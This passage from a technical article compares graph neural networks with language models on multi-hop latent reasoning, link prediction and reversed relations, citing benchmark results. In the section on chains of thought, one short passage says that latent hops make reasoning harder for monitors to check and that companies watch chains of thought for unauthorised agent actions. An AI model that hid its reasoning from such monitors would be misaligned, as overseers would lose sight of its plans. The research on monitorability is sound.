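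Over-squashing matters less if distant nodes have little useful information, and Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue in *Position* that this is usually so. They tested GCNII, a design that stops node vectors from becoming too similar in deep networks, on classifying papers in the Cora citation graph. It got 76.3 percent right with both two layers and 64. NBFNet's results on FB15K-237 also levelled off after about six layers.

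But a benchmark on which only local information helps can't show how well a network would use distant information. Alon and Yahav found that distant information did help on some real data. When they connected every pair of atoms in the last layer of networks that predict molecular properties, the error fell by 42 percent. Chained questions also need distant information, since the answer lies at the end of a specified path. These questions should be easier for NBFNet than the tree task, because only the source node starts with a nonzero vector, so the network doesn't have to compress the starting information of every other node.

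### Newly taught facts

A language model that has to recall its facts can fail at the second hop even when it knows both facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written steps. They tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

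The models recalled the single facts and could usually join them in writing. Without written steps, their answers were no better than chance.

One possible reason is that the network stored some facts in the wrong order. If a model looks up Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's spouse, it finds the bridge entity too late. But if the order were random, about half the pairs should still work. Balesni and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but this did not help. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

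The results were better when one of the facts was familiar. Balesni and colleagues made 17 sets of facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language. They then asked Llama 3 two-hop questions, such as who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the familiar ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Each question required both facts, so the model combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both.

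This difference surprised Balesni and colleagues, who did not explain it. Practice during training may explain it, because small transformers could use a fact as a second step only if they had used it that way in training. A pretrained model may have had such practice with the creator of Python, but not with Hay's birthplace. In all 17 sets, the new fact came first and the familiar one second. If practice is the reason, reversing this order should bring accuracy back down to chance.

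Their own hypothesis is that training on separate facts doesn't make the model's two representations of the bridge entity match. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but to read "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The DiscoLoop experiments later found and corrected such a mismatch in a looped transformer.

### Familiar facts

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published tests that used only facts the models had learned in pretraining. A typical two-hop question asks for the element whose atomic number equals a certain person's age at death. Longer questions add lookups of US states by the order in which they joined the union, or of award winners by year. The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt designed each type of question to have many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent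 of the time.

| Share correct | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. The filler tokens were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They are the same for every question, so they can't contain written steps, and they don't add layers to the network. But they give the model more positions for parallel computation, which may let it try more lookups.

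Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have done some reasoning that the service didn't show. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10 percent. The model's failure at four hops is some evidence against this, because four hops would have been easy with hidden reasoning.

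Gemini's accuracy was 60 percent at two hops, 34 percent at three, and near chance at four. If each join were equally likely to succeed, the two-hop result would imply 36 percent at three hops and 22 percent at four, so a steady accumulation of errors doesn't explain the drop at four hops. The model may run out of layers after three hops, although the longer questions also combined different kinds of facts.

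The difficulty comes mainly from having to recall facts in sequence. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, which a model can look up in parallel, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 36.0 percent and Opus 4.5's to 7.3 percent. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 percent, though Gemini's fell from 60 to 53.

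*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in newer open models. It used chains of up to six facts from Wikidata and tested each model only on chains whose facts the model could recall one at a time. With reasoning turned off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions, at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops, and 2 to 6 percent of six-hop questions. The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts.

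Some of the two-hop successes may come from shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked non-adjacent entities or one entity's name contained a later one. Yang's team had gone further and searched training text for documents that mentioned both ends of the chain.

### GPT-6 Astra and repeated layers

In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions. Both models were instructed to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported that neither used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions shows the effect of extra hops by lengthening the same chain. The shortest version starts from Belgrade, goes to the inventor its airport is named after, counts the letters in the surname, and asks for the element with that atomic number. The longer versions identify Belgrade through the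 Danube, the Danube through the town of Ulm, and Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two or three. The test was informal and had only 24 questions, and repeated runs of one question measure only how reliably the model answers that question. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and Subramani had made up many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

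One possible explanation is that Astra runs some of its layers more than once, which The Information reported shortly before the model's release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised the report as alarming and said they had limited how much the model uses this design. Raschka considers it very likely that Astra loops some layers, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone probably does not explain the gain, because GPT-4 did poorly at even two hops in Greenblatt's tests.

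Subramani suggests that repeating layers helps by giving the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. This would fit the experiments with small looped transformers, which could use isolated facts as a second step. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) provides separate evidence, described by Raschka, that reusing layers barely changed how much a network could memorise but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. However, Raschka attributes most of Astra's overall improvement to better training methods and data.

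Small models can follow much longer chains when their layers are repeated. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports tests on chains of up to 25 hops. A model trained with a fixed number of passes through the layers solved chains of up to 15 hops after seven passes, and more passes did not help. A model trained with a variable number of passes solved longer chains with each added pass, reaching 25 hops after ten. Both models solved about two hops per pass.

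### The cost in layers and training data

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training a model needs for each extra hop. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, with 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each fact linked a person in one of five groups of 100 to a person in the next group. Every question started with someone in the first group, so there were 20² × 100 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions. The models were trained on all the single facts and some of the multi-hop questions, then tested on other questions with the same number of hops.

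| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions used | Share of all questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

For three and four hops, these were the smallest amounts tested that gave more than 80 percent accuracy. Half as much data gave only 4.9 percent at three hops and 6.3 percent at four. The share of all questions needed for training fell as chains got longer, but the number needed grew tenfold with each hop. On a smaller set of facts with ten relations, the number grew about four- or fivefold with each hop.

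Most of the extra training examples are needed to cover the many ways relations can be combined. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. It still had to follow four facts, but it had far fewer combinations of relations to learn.

A model that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Training on all three kinds at once helped much less. The model seems to learn the later lookups more easily once it has a working circuit for the earlier ones.

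Large-scale pretraining doesn't necessarily give models enough practice at taking multiple hops without writing them down. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens, answered a one-hop question about a birth year almost perfectly. On the two-hop version, most models scored near chance, and only the eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent.

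Each hop also takes up layers. In the trained four-hop model, Yao and colleagues found that the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second in the next two, and the later ones further up. They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers:

L ≥ k / (8 p d H)

Here k is the number of hops, p the number of bits per stored number, d the length of the vectors, and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound applies to the worst-case set of relations and assumes that the starting entity doesn't affect which positions the network attends to.

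The proof shows that a network of fixed width eventually needs more layers as chains get longer. The practical limits come from what models learn in training, and the bound is far too loose to explain failures at four hops. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops.

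### The cost in size

Ravfogel and colleagues prove results about how large a network has to be to answer k-hop questions about N entities and R relations. They describe two ways a network can answer these questions without written steps. The first looks up one fact per layer, so each of the k layers contains a table of all N × R facts. This method resembles the two-hop circuit. A looped network could reuse a single table for every hop.

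In the second method, each entity's vector contains the answers to all the chains that start from it, and the layers select the right one. With R relations there are Rᵏ chains of k hops, so ten relations give 10 answers for one hop, 100 for two and 10,000 for four. A GNN's neighbourhoods also grow this way, and in both cases a single vector has to hold information about many surrounding entities.

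The table applies their formulas to four-hop questions with 2,048 entities and 16 relations. It leaves out constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Layers | Numbers in each vector | Width of each layer's feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | 4 | 19 | 32,768 |
| Store all chains in advance | 4 | 720,900 | 720,896 |
| Write each step down | 1 | 180 | 176 |

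Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, without written steps, a network can't answer every question correctly if both its vectors and its other weights are too small. But for vectors of intermediate size, the minimum they prove is much lower than what their methods need, so more compact solutions may exist.

In the paper's experiments, one-layer models that wrote out their steps and used learned entity vectors answered questions of up to four hops almost perfectly. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the numbers of hops and relations increased. This gap is partly due to the lack of layers, since both of the paper's methods without written steps need one layer per hop.

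### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought avoids most of these problems. Once the model has written that Ben's supervisor is Chen, the next step starts again from the first layer, so the model can use the fact about Delft whichever layer stores it. It also reads the bridge entity in a familiar form. It has to know how to split a question into steps, but it doesn't need practice with every combination of relations. In the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, writing an entity's name also retrieves that entity's own vector, so no vector has to contain answers several hops away.

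Errors can still accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will get ten steps in a row right about 90 percent of the time. Even so, reasoning before answering improves accuracy a lot. When Claude Opus 4.5 could do this on Greenblatt's questions, it got more than 95 percent right at every number of hops, including four.

A language model using a chain of thought works more like a program searching a graph. It follows an edge from its current entity and writes down where the edge leads. It can go back and try another edge, and it can take more steps than the model has layers. NBFNet instead updates every entity in each layer and scores all candidates after a fixed number of layers, without choosing a path.

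A model can answer a chained question by following one path, but a deducible edge requires more searching. To work out what R17 means, the model would have to write out the connections of several other students and compare them. No single path determines a probable edge, such as Ana's next co-author, so the model would have to list many paths and weigh them together, which NBFNet does in one run.

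The search also depends on the model's memory. If the model recalls the wrong supervisor for Ben, it will look up the wrong person's workplace, even if every later step is correct. A GNN reads its edges from the graph, so it can't make that mistake unless the graph is wrong.

Models can combine written and latent steps. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two hops for each written step could reason twice as deeply with a chain of thought of the same length. It would also leave out half of the intermediate entities, which would make its reasoning harder to check. Fortune reports that companies monitor chains of thought to catch AI agents taking unauthorised actions. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly for this reason, but they suggest testing such monitoring directly on agents, because the facts an agent needs for a harmful plan may already be in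 its prompt.

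## Graph in the input or graph in the weights

A GNN such as NBFNet reads the graph's edges each time it runs, while a language model usually has to recall facts from its weights. Comparisons between them therefore tend to vary both the architecture and the location of the graph. Changing only the location can have a very large effect. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely answers three-hop questions correctly from memory, but it made no mistakes on them when its prompt contained all the facts. Smaller models often fail even with the facts in the prompt, so training matters too.

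### Attention as message passing

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, argues that a transformer is a GNN whose nodes are the tokens of a text, with an edge between every pair. In each layer, token i receives a message from every token j:

hᵢ′ = MLP( LayerNorm( hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V hⱼ ) ), where wᵢⱼ = exp( Q hᵢ · K hⱼ ) / Σₖ exp( Q hᵢ · K hₖ ).

Q, K and V are learned matrices. The attention weight wᵢⱼ sets how much token j contributes to token i, and the weights for each token add up to one. LayerNorm rescales the result, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. GAT, the GNN with attention, weights its messages with almost the same formula but sums only over node i's neighbours.

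Suppose the tokens are the five researchers and all of Ana's attention scores are equal. GAT gives Ben and Dara, her two co-authors, half the weight each. The transformer gives a fifth to each of the five, including Ana. It can approximate GAT by learning higher scores for Ana's neighbours. If Ben's and Dara's scores are 5 points above the rest, they get 49.5 percent each, and the other three share the remaining 1 percent. But the transformer has to learn which tokens to favour, while GAT gets this information from the graph.

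Joshi finds this freedom useful when nobody knows the right graph in advance. Positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens, then act as hints about structure that the network can ignore. Joshi also notes that graphics chips run a transformer's dense matrix calculations much faster than a GNN's scattered messages, which has helped transformers become widely used.

The equation leaves out two things that matter for language models. In most of them, a token receives messages only from itself and earlier tokens. The nodes are also the tokens in the text, not the entities the model learned about in training. The question "Where does Ben's supervisor work?" contains no token for Chen or Delft, so attention can't pass a message from either, and the facts about them have to come from the weights. If the prompt states both facts, attention can connect their tokens. Joshi's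 argument therefore fits a graph in the input much better than a graph in the weights.

### A transformer that reads a subgraph

With PENCIL, Truong and colleagues test how well a transformer predicts links when it gets the graph as input. For each candidate pair, PENCIL samples a small subgraph around the two nodes and turns every node in it into a token. Each token contains the node's number in the subgraph and a list of its neighbours. PENCIL always numbers the two candidate nodes 0 and 1 and numbers the others at random.

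For Ana and Chen, three of the five tokens could look like this, with Ben as number 2 and Dara as number 3:

| Node | Own number | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Chen | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Eli | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 |

Ana's and Chen's neighbour lists have a 1 in the same two places, so their dot product is 2, the number of co-authors they share. A plain GNN without node information can't compute this number, but here the network only has to compare two lists in its input.

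Truong and colleagues call PENCIL a plain transformer, but each layer has an extra part:

Z = T(H), then H′ = Z + P(AZ).

T is an ordinary transformer layer, A is the subgraph's adjacency matrix, and P is a learned matrix. The term P(AZ) passes vectors along the given edges, which is message passing. If T left its input unchanged, the whole layer would be an ordinary GNN layer.

The extra term makes a big difference. The table shows PENCIL's results with the term and after Truong and colleagues removed it, alongside results for other methods under the same protocol. Neither version used node features.

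| | Cora, MRR | PubMed, MRR | ogbl-collab, Hits@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENCIL | 42.2% | 38.3% | 66.9% |
| PENCIL without the extra term | 34.6% | 21.5% | 53.4% |
| GCN | 32.5% | 19.9% | 55.0% |
| NBFNet | 37.7% | 44.7% | not available |
| Adamic-Adar | 31.9% | 16.7% | 64.2% |

Without message passing, PENCIL does about as well as a GCN, and on ogbl-collab it falls well behind Adamic-Adar. Attention over tokens that describe the edges is evidently not enough to explain its success.

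PENCIL does best on large graphs. Under HeaRT, the protocol with plausible false pairs, it had the highest MRR in its paper's comparison on ogbl-collab (8.2 percent), ogbl-ppa (45.4 percent) and the drug network ogbl-ddi (14.1 percent). SP4LP, which was not in that comparison, did better on ogbl-collab. On Cora, PENCIL reached at most 14.6 percent, less than a plain GCN. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about graphs and must learn more from examples.

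They also trained networks of similar size to reproduce the fixed link prediction formulas on Cora. Plain GNNs barely improved at counting shared neighbours when they had more layers, while GNNs with the candidate pair marked improved a lot with two layers. A single-layer PENCIL had a lower error than all of them, and its estimates of the Katz index and the shortest path kept improving with more layers. The neighbour lists probably explain much of PENCIL's advantage, because the plain GNNs started with the same value at every node.

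Truong and colleagues prove that PENCIL can compute the Katz index and estimate the number of shared neighbours. Their proofs disable attention and rely on message passing, so they do not show how much attention contributes.

An experiment with artificial graphs separates the effect of attention from the effect of the input's form more clearly. Nodes in the same cluster tended to be linked, and in one version the node features were random noise. GAT's MRR was 6.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for PENCIL and 40.7 percent for a GCN. GAT sets its attention weights by comparing node features, which were useless here, whereas PENCIL's tokens also describe the edges. Two networks with similar attention formulas can therefore perform very differently, depending on how they receive the graph.

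PENCIL has 22 to 146 times fewer parameters than its closest competitors, but those competitors store a vector for every node. A three-layer PENCIL has 10.2 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as a three-layer GAT. Like SEAL, PENCIL has to process a new subgraph for each candidate pair.

### Several hops with the facts in the prompt

Greenblatt's tests of latent reasoning included a version that required no recall. The prompt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of the physicists who won the Nobel Prize each year. The model still had to answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 was right every time with two and three hops, and more than 75 percent of the time with four.

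Opus 4.5 did far worse from memory, scoring below even Opus 4. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly. With tables, the model only has to match a piece of text at each hop and read the entry beside it. Attention can reach that entry in every layer, whereas a fact in the weights may be stored in a layer that the model has already passed.

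Repetition may help because the model processes text from left to right. In the first copy of the material, it has no access to what comes later, but by the second copy it has already processed both the question and the tables.

The two-hop birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* is much simpler, but smaller models mostly fail it. In seven sentences, the prompt states the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Only the eight-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

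The models had almost no trouble with one-hop questions but struggled with two-hop questions. Rewording the questions did not help, and neither did hybrid designs that combined attention with other kinds of layers.

Several differences could explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better. It is a finished commercial model, while the eight-billion-parameter models had only gone through pretraining. Greenblatt's prompts also repeated the material and put each relation in its own table. *Physics of Language Models* recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. In earlier work cited there, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly from data designed to teach it. But models seem to learn the skill slowly from ordinary text.

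A graph can be harder for a model to use in the prompt than in its weights. In the path-star experiments, small transformers found routes through graphs they had memorised but could only guess when the edges were in the prompt.

The architecture matters more when the facts are in the prompt than when they are in the weights. *Physics of Language Models* also tested linear models, such as Mamba2, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer keeps separate vectors for every token. With five birth years spread through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model with eight billion parameters found the right year 68.2 percent of the time, while both transformers of that size found it more than 97 percent of the time. But on standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, the linear models did as well as the transformers or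 slightly better.

### Link prediction from a prompt

*Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* tests language models and GNNs on the same four graphs, two from citation databases, one from arXiv and one from an online shop. The prompt describes two nodes and their neighbours within two hops, and the language model must decide whether an edge joins the two nodes. Half of the test pairs are connected, so random guessing gets 50 percent right.

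| Model | Node text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | as numerical features | 88.5% |
| OFA, a GNN that uses text vectors from a language model | yes | 96.3% |
| Llama 8B, not tuned | yes | 87.4% |
| Llama 8B, tuned for the task | yes | 97.1% |
| Llama 8B, not tuned | no | 81.9% |
| Llama 8B, tuned for the task | no | 94.9% |

When the models receive text, the tuned language model beats the best GNN by less than one point. It beats the GCN by much more, but those two models receive the text in different forms, so the larger gap is weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

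The results without text are more informative because the prompt contains only node numbers, so the tuned Llama 8B must have used the graph to reach 94.9 percent accuracy. But it may not have needed much reasoning. If a number appears in both nodes' two-hop lists, a path of at most four steps connects them, so comparing the lists could be enough to identify many true pairs. Accuracy was 85.3 percent with one-hop lists, which can only be used this way to find two-step paths. Testing with harder false pairs would show whether the model can do more than find a short path.

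The paper explains the effect of tuning through attention, much as Joshi does. Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens, including the neighbours' tokens, and tuning should teach the model to give those more weight. If so, what the model learns should carry over to other graphs. After tuning on arXiv citations, Llama 8B was right for 95.4 percent of pairs in the shop's product graph, while a GCN trained on the same citations was right for 67.1 percent. The GCN was at a disadvantage because the two graphs have different node features, which the researchers had to convert.

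These models still have trouble following edges exactly. A standard shortest-path algorithm would answer every shortest-path question correctly, but on random graphs of 10 to 20 nodes, a tuned Llama 8B answered 57.0 percent correctly and GPT-4o answered 41.7 percent.

In an early study, *Knowledge Graph Large Language Model (KG-LLM) for Link Prediction* (2024), Shu, Chen and colleagues gave the language model even more help. Each prompt contained a path of up to five hops, and the model had to say whether an edge also joined the two ends of the path. For example, the prompt might state that Ben supervised Ana and Chen supervised Ben, and the model would have to decide whether Ana and Chen had a direct link. This resembles predicting a deducible edge, except that the model doesn't have to find the path.

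On FB15K-237, a tuned seven-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the best GNN and 0.48 for TransE, which is about the same as guessing. Shu and colleagues built the test from entities that were not in the training graph, which severely disadvantages methods like TransE that learn a separate vector for each entity. Their main version of the prompts also included entity names and trained Gemma to write out its reasoning. Without the names, the written reasoning and the instructions, Gemma's AUC fell to 0.73, so its lead came partly from information and training that the GNNs did not have.

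### Training a graph into the weights

In *GRIP*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same graph either in the prompt or in the weights of the same language model. To store the graph in the weights, GRIP uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The model first learns to reproduce descriptions of the nodes and edges and summaries of parts of the graph. It then practises answering questions about one edge or several.

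The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. For the first three graphs, the model had to name the relation between two entities. WN18RR contains relations between word meanings, Scene Graph describes the contents of images, and CLEGR consists of artificial subway networks.

| Accuracy | No graph | Graph in the prompt | Graph in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 88.8% |
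| WN18RR | 14.7% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| CoDEx-M | 83.1% | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Scene Graph | 3.5% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| CLEGR | 15.8% | 33.5% | 27.7% |

Storing the graph in the weights worked better for the three large graphs, while putting it in the prompt worked better for the two kinds of small graph. Size is one likely reason. Writing out all of FB15K-237 would take more than 10 million tokens, so the prompt contained only a sample of the edges around the two entities. Feng and colleagues suggest that incomplete or distracting samples caused the drop on CoDEx-M. The small Scene Graph and CLEGR graphs fit in the prompt whole.

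Another reason is that GRIP's training included questions very similar to the ones in the knowledge graph tests, while the prompted model had no extra training. When Feng and colleagues left the questions about single nodes and edges out of training, GRIP's accuracy on FB15K-237 fell from 88.8 to 81.3 percent, less than two points above the model without the graph. A fairer test would also train the prompted model to answer such questions from sampled edges.

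Putting the graph in both the prompt and the weights can help. On Scene Graph, Llama 8B got 67.1 percent right with the graph in the prompt alone and 74.0 percent with it in both. But Qwen's accuracy on CLEGR fell from 33.5 percent with the prompt alone to 31.5 percent with both.

How the prompt presents the graph also matters. Feng and colleagues wrote the same Scene Graph edges in two ways. Qwen answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly when the edges used full names, as in "the bird is above the man", and 46.6 percent when the prompt listed the names once and described the edges by number, as in "3 is above 1". The numbered version is less than half as long, but the model has to look up what each number refers to, which adds steps to every question. Language models are also sensitive to the order of the edges, which makes no difference to an ordinary GNN.

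GRIP gives some evidence about where a transformer can best store a graph. Training only the feed-forward layers scored 53.3 percent on Scene Graph, compared with 43.1 percent for training only attention. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers hold many of a model's facts, and is a reason not to describe language models by their attention alone.

Training Llama 8B on FB15K-237 took 15,850 seconds. After training, each question took 10.6 milliseconds, down from 83.4 milliseconds with sampled edges in the prompt. At that rate, the time saved matches the training time after about 218,000 questions.

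### Systems that divide the work

A GNN can also select which facts go into a language model's prompt. *HyperReCo* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a GNN to find documents for multi-hop questions. It represents each document as a hyperedge, an edge that can join any number of nodes. The nodes are the people, places and other entities that the document mentions.

Suppose one document says that Chen supervised Ben and another says that Chen works in Delft. The first document's hyperedge contains Ben and Chen, and the second's contains Chen and Delft. A search for Ben's name would find only the first document. In HyperReCo, documents pass messages to their entities and entities pass messages back to their documents, so Chen's node can carry information from the first document to the second. The messages depend on the question. After several layers, the GNN scores every document and passes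 the highest-scoring ones to the language model.

The system also tells the language model how the documents are connected. To estimate how much Chen's node contributed to the second document's score s, Zhao and colleagues measure how s responds to small changes in two messages:

g = ½ ( ∂s/∂γ₁ + ∂s/∂γ₂ )

Here γ₁ scales the message from the first document to Chen, and γ₂ scales the message from Chen to the second document. The system uses these values, along with the documents' scores, to give each possible connection a strength b, which it converts into a cost:

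cost = log( 1 + μ/b )

μ is the median strength for that question. With natural logarithms, a connection of median strength costs 0.69, and one three times as strong costs 0.29. The system then selects connections that keep the total cost low, with a penalty for leaving relevant documents unconnected to the highest-scoring one. It writes the resulting paths into the prompt together with the documents. The method is similar to the way Zhu and colleagues identified the paths behind NBFNet's predictions.

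On all three multi-hop datasets, HyperReCo found the relevant documents more often than the methods Zhao and colleagues compared it with. They also report that the written paths improved the language model's answers, so the model apparently benefits from receiving the connections as well as the documents. However, the sensitivity measure describes how the GNN scored the documents and doesn't show that the language model follows the same path.

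Other combined systems, such as GA-S2S and those Xu, You and Ma tested, gave mixed evidence about whether the GNN itself helps. HyperReCo instead uses its GNN to find documents for the language model, which can't use any that the GNN misses.

HyperReCo builds its connections from entities that the documents share, so it helps with chained questions whose facts are in those documents. If no document says where Chen works, the system can still connect Ben to Chen, but it has no path to Delft.

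## Reversed relations, new entities and changed facts

A program that reads its graph when it makes a prediction can follow an edge backwards, take in a new node or use a corrected edge without retraining. A model that stores the graph in its weights often needs more training for each of these. Most language models have this problem, as do link predictors that learn a separate vector for every node.

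### From Ben back to Chen

Suppose the only record of Ben's supervisor is the triple (Chen, supervised, Ben). A question about Ben's supervisor starts from Ben, so it runs against the direction of the edge. NBFNet sends messages only along the direction of an edge, so a message from Ben could not use this one to reach Chen. This is why it needs the reversed copy of every triple:

(h, r, t) → (t, r⁻¹, h)

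The new edge, (Ben, supervised⁻¹, Chen), has its own learned weights and works like any other. Message passing alone would not let the GNN reverse relations, so people add these inverse edges when they prepare its data.

Training a language model on "Chen supervised Ben" makes "Ben" more probable after "Chen supervised". To answer "Who is Ben's supervisor?", the model has to predict "Chen" after "Ben's supervisor is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training does not directly reinforce this second prediction.

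The four views lead to different expectations for reversed relations. If the model looks facts up, it should be unable to retrieve a fact stored under Chen when it starts from Ben. If linked entities simply lie close together, reversal should require no extra learning, because Φ(Ben)ᵀΦ(Chen) equals Φ(Chen)ᵀΦ(Ben). The path formula can go from Ben to Chen only if the model has learned an inverse edge, perhaps from other people's facts stated in both directions. A model that relies on facts about the nodes should do equally well in both directions, at least for a mutual relation such as co-authorship.

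Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. The training data also stated some other facts in both orders, so the model had examples of the pattern. The lookup view predicts this failure to reverse facts, and the failure counts against the simplest version of the map.

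The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. The models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, but *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a weaker model, still preferred a wrong name when reversing a father-son relation stated in its prompt.

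### Why the direction matters

Transformers can learn to reverse facts in some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained them on facts in which each entity had its own learned vector and no name. The training data contained both directions of every fact for one group of entities, and only one direction for another group. The models' mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on the missing directions was between 0.81 and 0.975. When they gave every entity a two-token name and shared each token among ten entities, accuracy fell to zero.

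Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. A network forms its representation of Chen in the lower layers when it reads his name, but in the upper layers when it predicts his name, and nothing forces the two to match. The DiscoLoop experiments found a similar mismatch between hops. The other reason is that people with similar names interfere with each other during training. Let a and b be the vectors of two such people, and α and β the activations that produce them. One training step changes a by

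Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss and η the step size. The first term is the change that a needs. The second spills over from b, and it grows as the two names activate more of the same neurons. In a graph, two researchers called J. Chen can be separate nodes, and a change to one leaves the other alone. In support of this explanation, a model that predicted entity vectors instead of names could reverse facts, and it did worse when more entities shared a token.

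The way a model represents relations also matters. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 27 transformers on a graph of 1,000 artificial families. For half the families, they left out the facts about who was whose father or mother, which the models could work out from facts about sons, daughters and spouses. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. The models trained with a weak penalty on large weights all did badly on the missing facts, but some trained with a stronger penalty got nearly all of those facts right.

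In a successful model, the researchers could read relations from the middle layers with the score

f(s, o) = sᵀ M o,

where s and o are the vectors of the two people and M is a matrix for the relation. Swapping s and o is the same as transposing M, so the transposed matrix for "husband" should work as a matrix for "wife", and it did. Multiplying two matrices gave a two-step relation. RESCAL, a link predictor from 2011, uses the same formula. With this score, the right answer could be identified more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing within the family, and the method failed on a model that could not reverse facts. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can develop something like a link predictor internally, although being able to read the structure doesn't prove that the model uses it. It also shows what the simple map lacks, which is a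 separate matrix for each relation.

### Remedies and newer models

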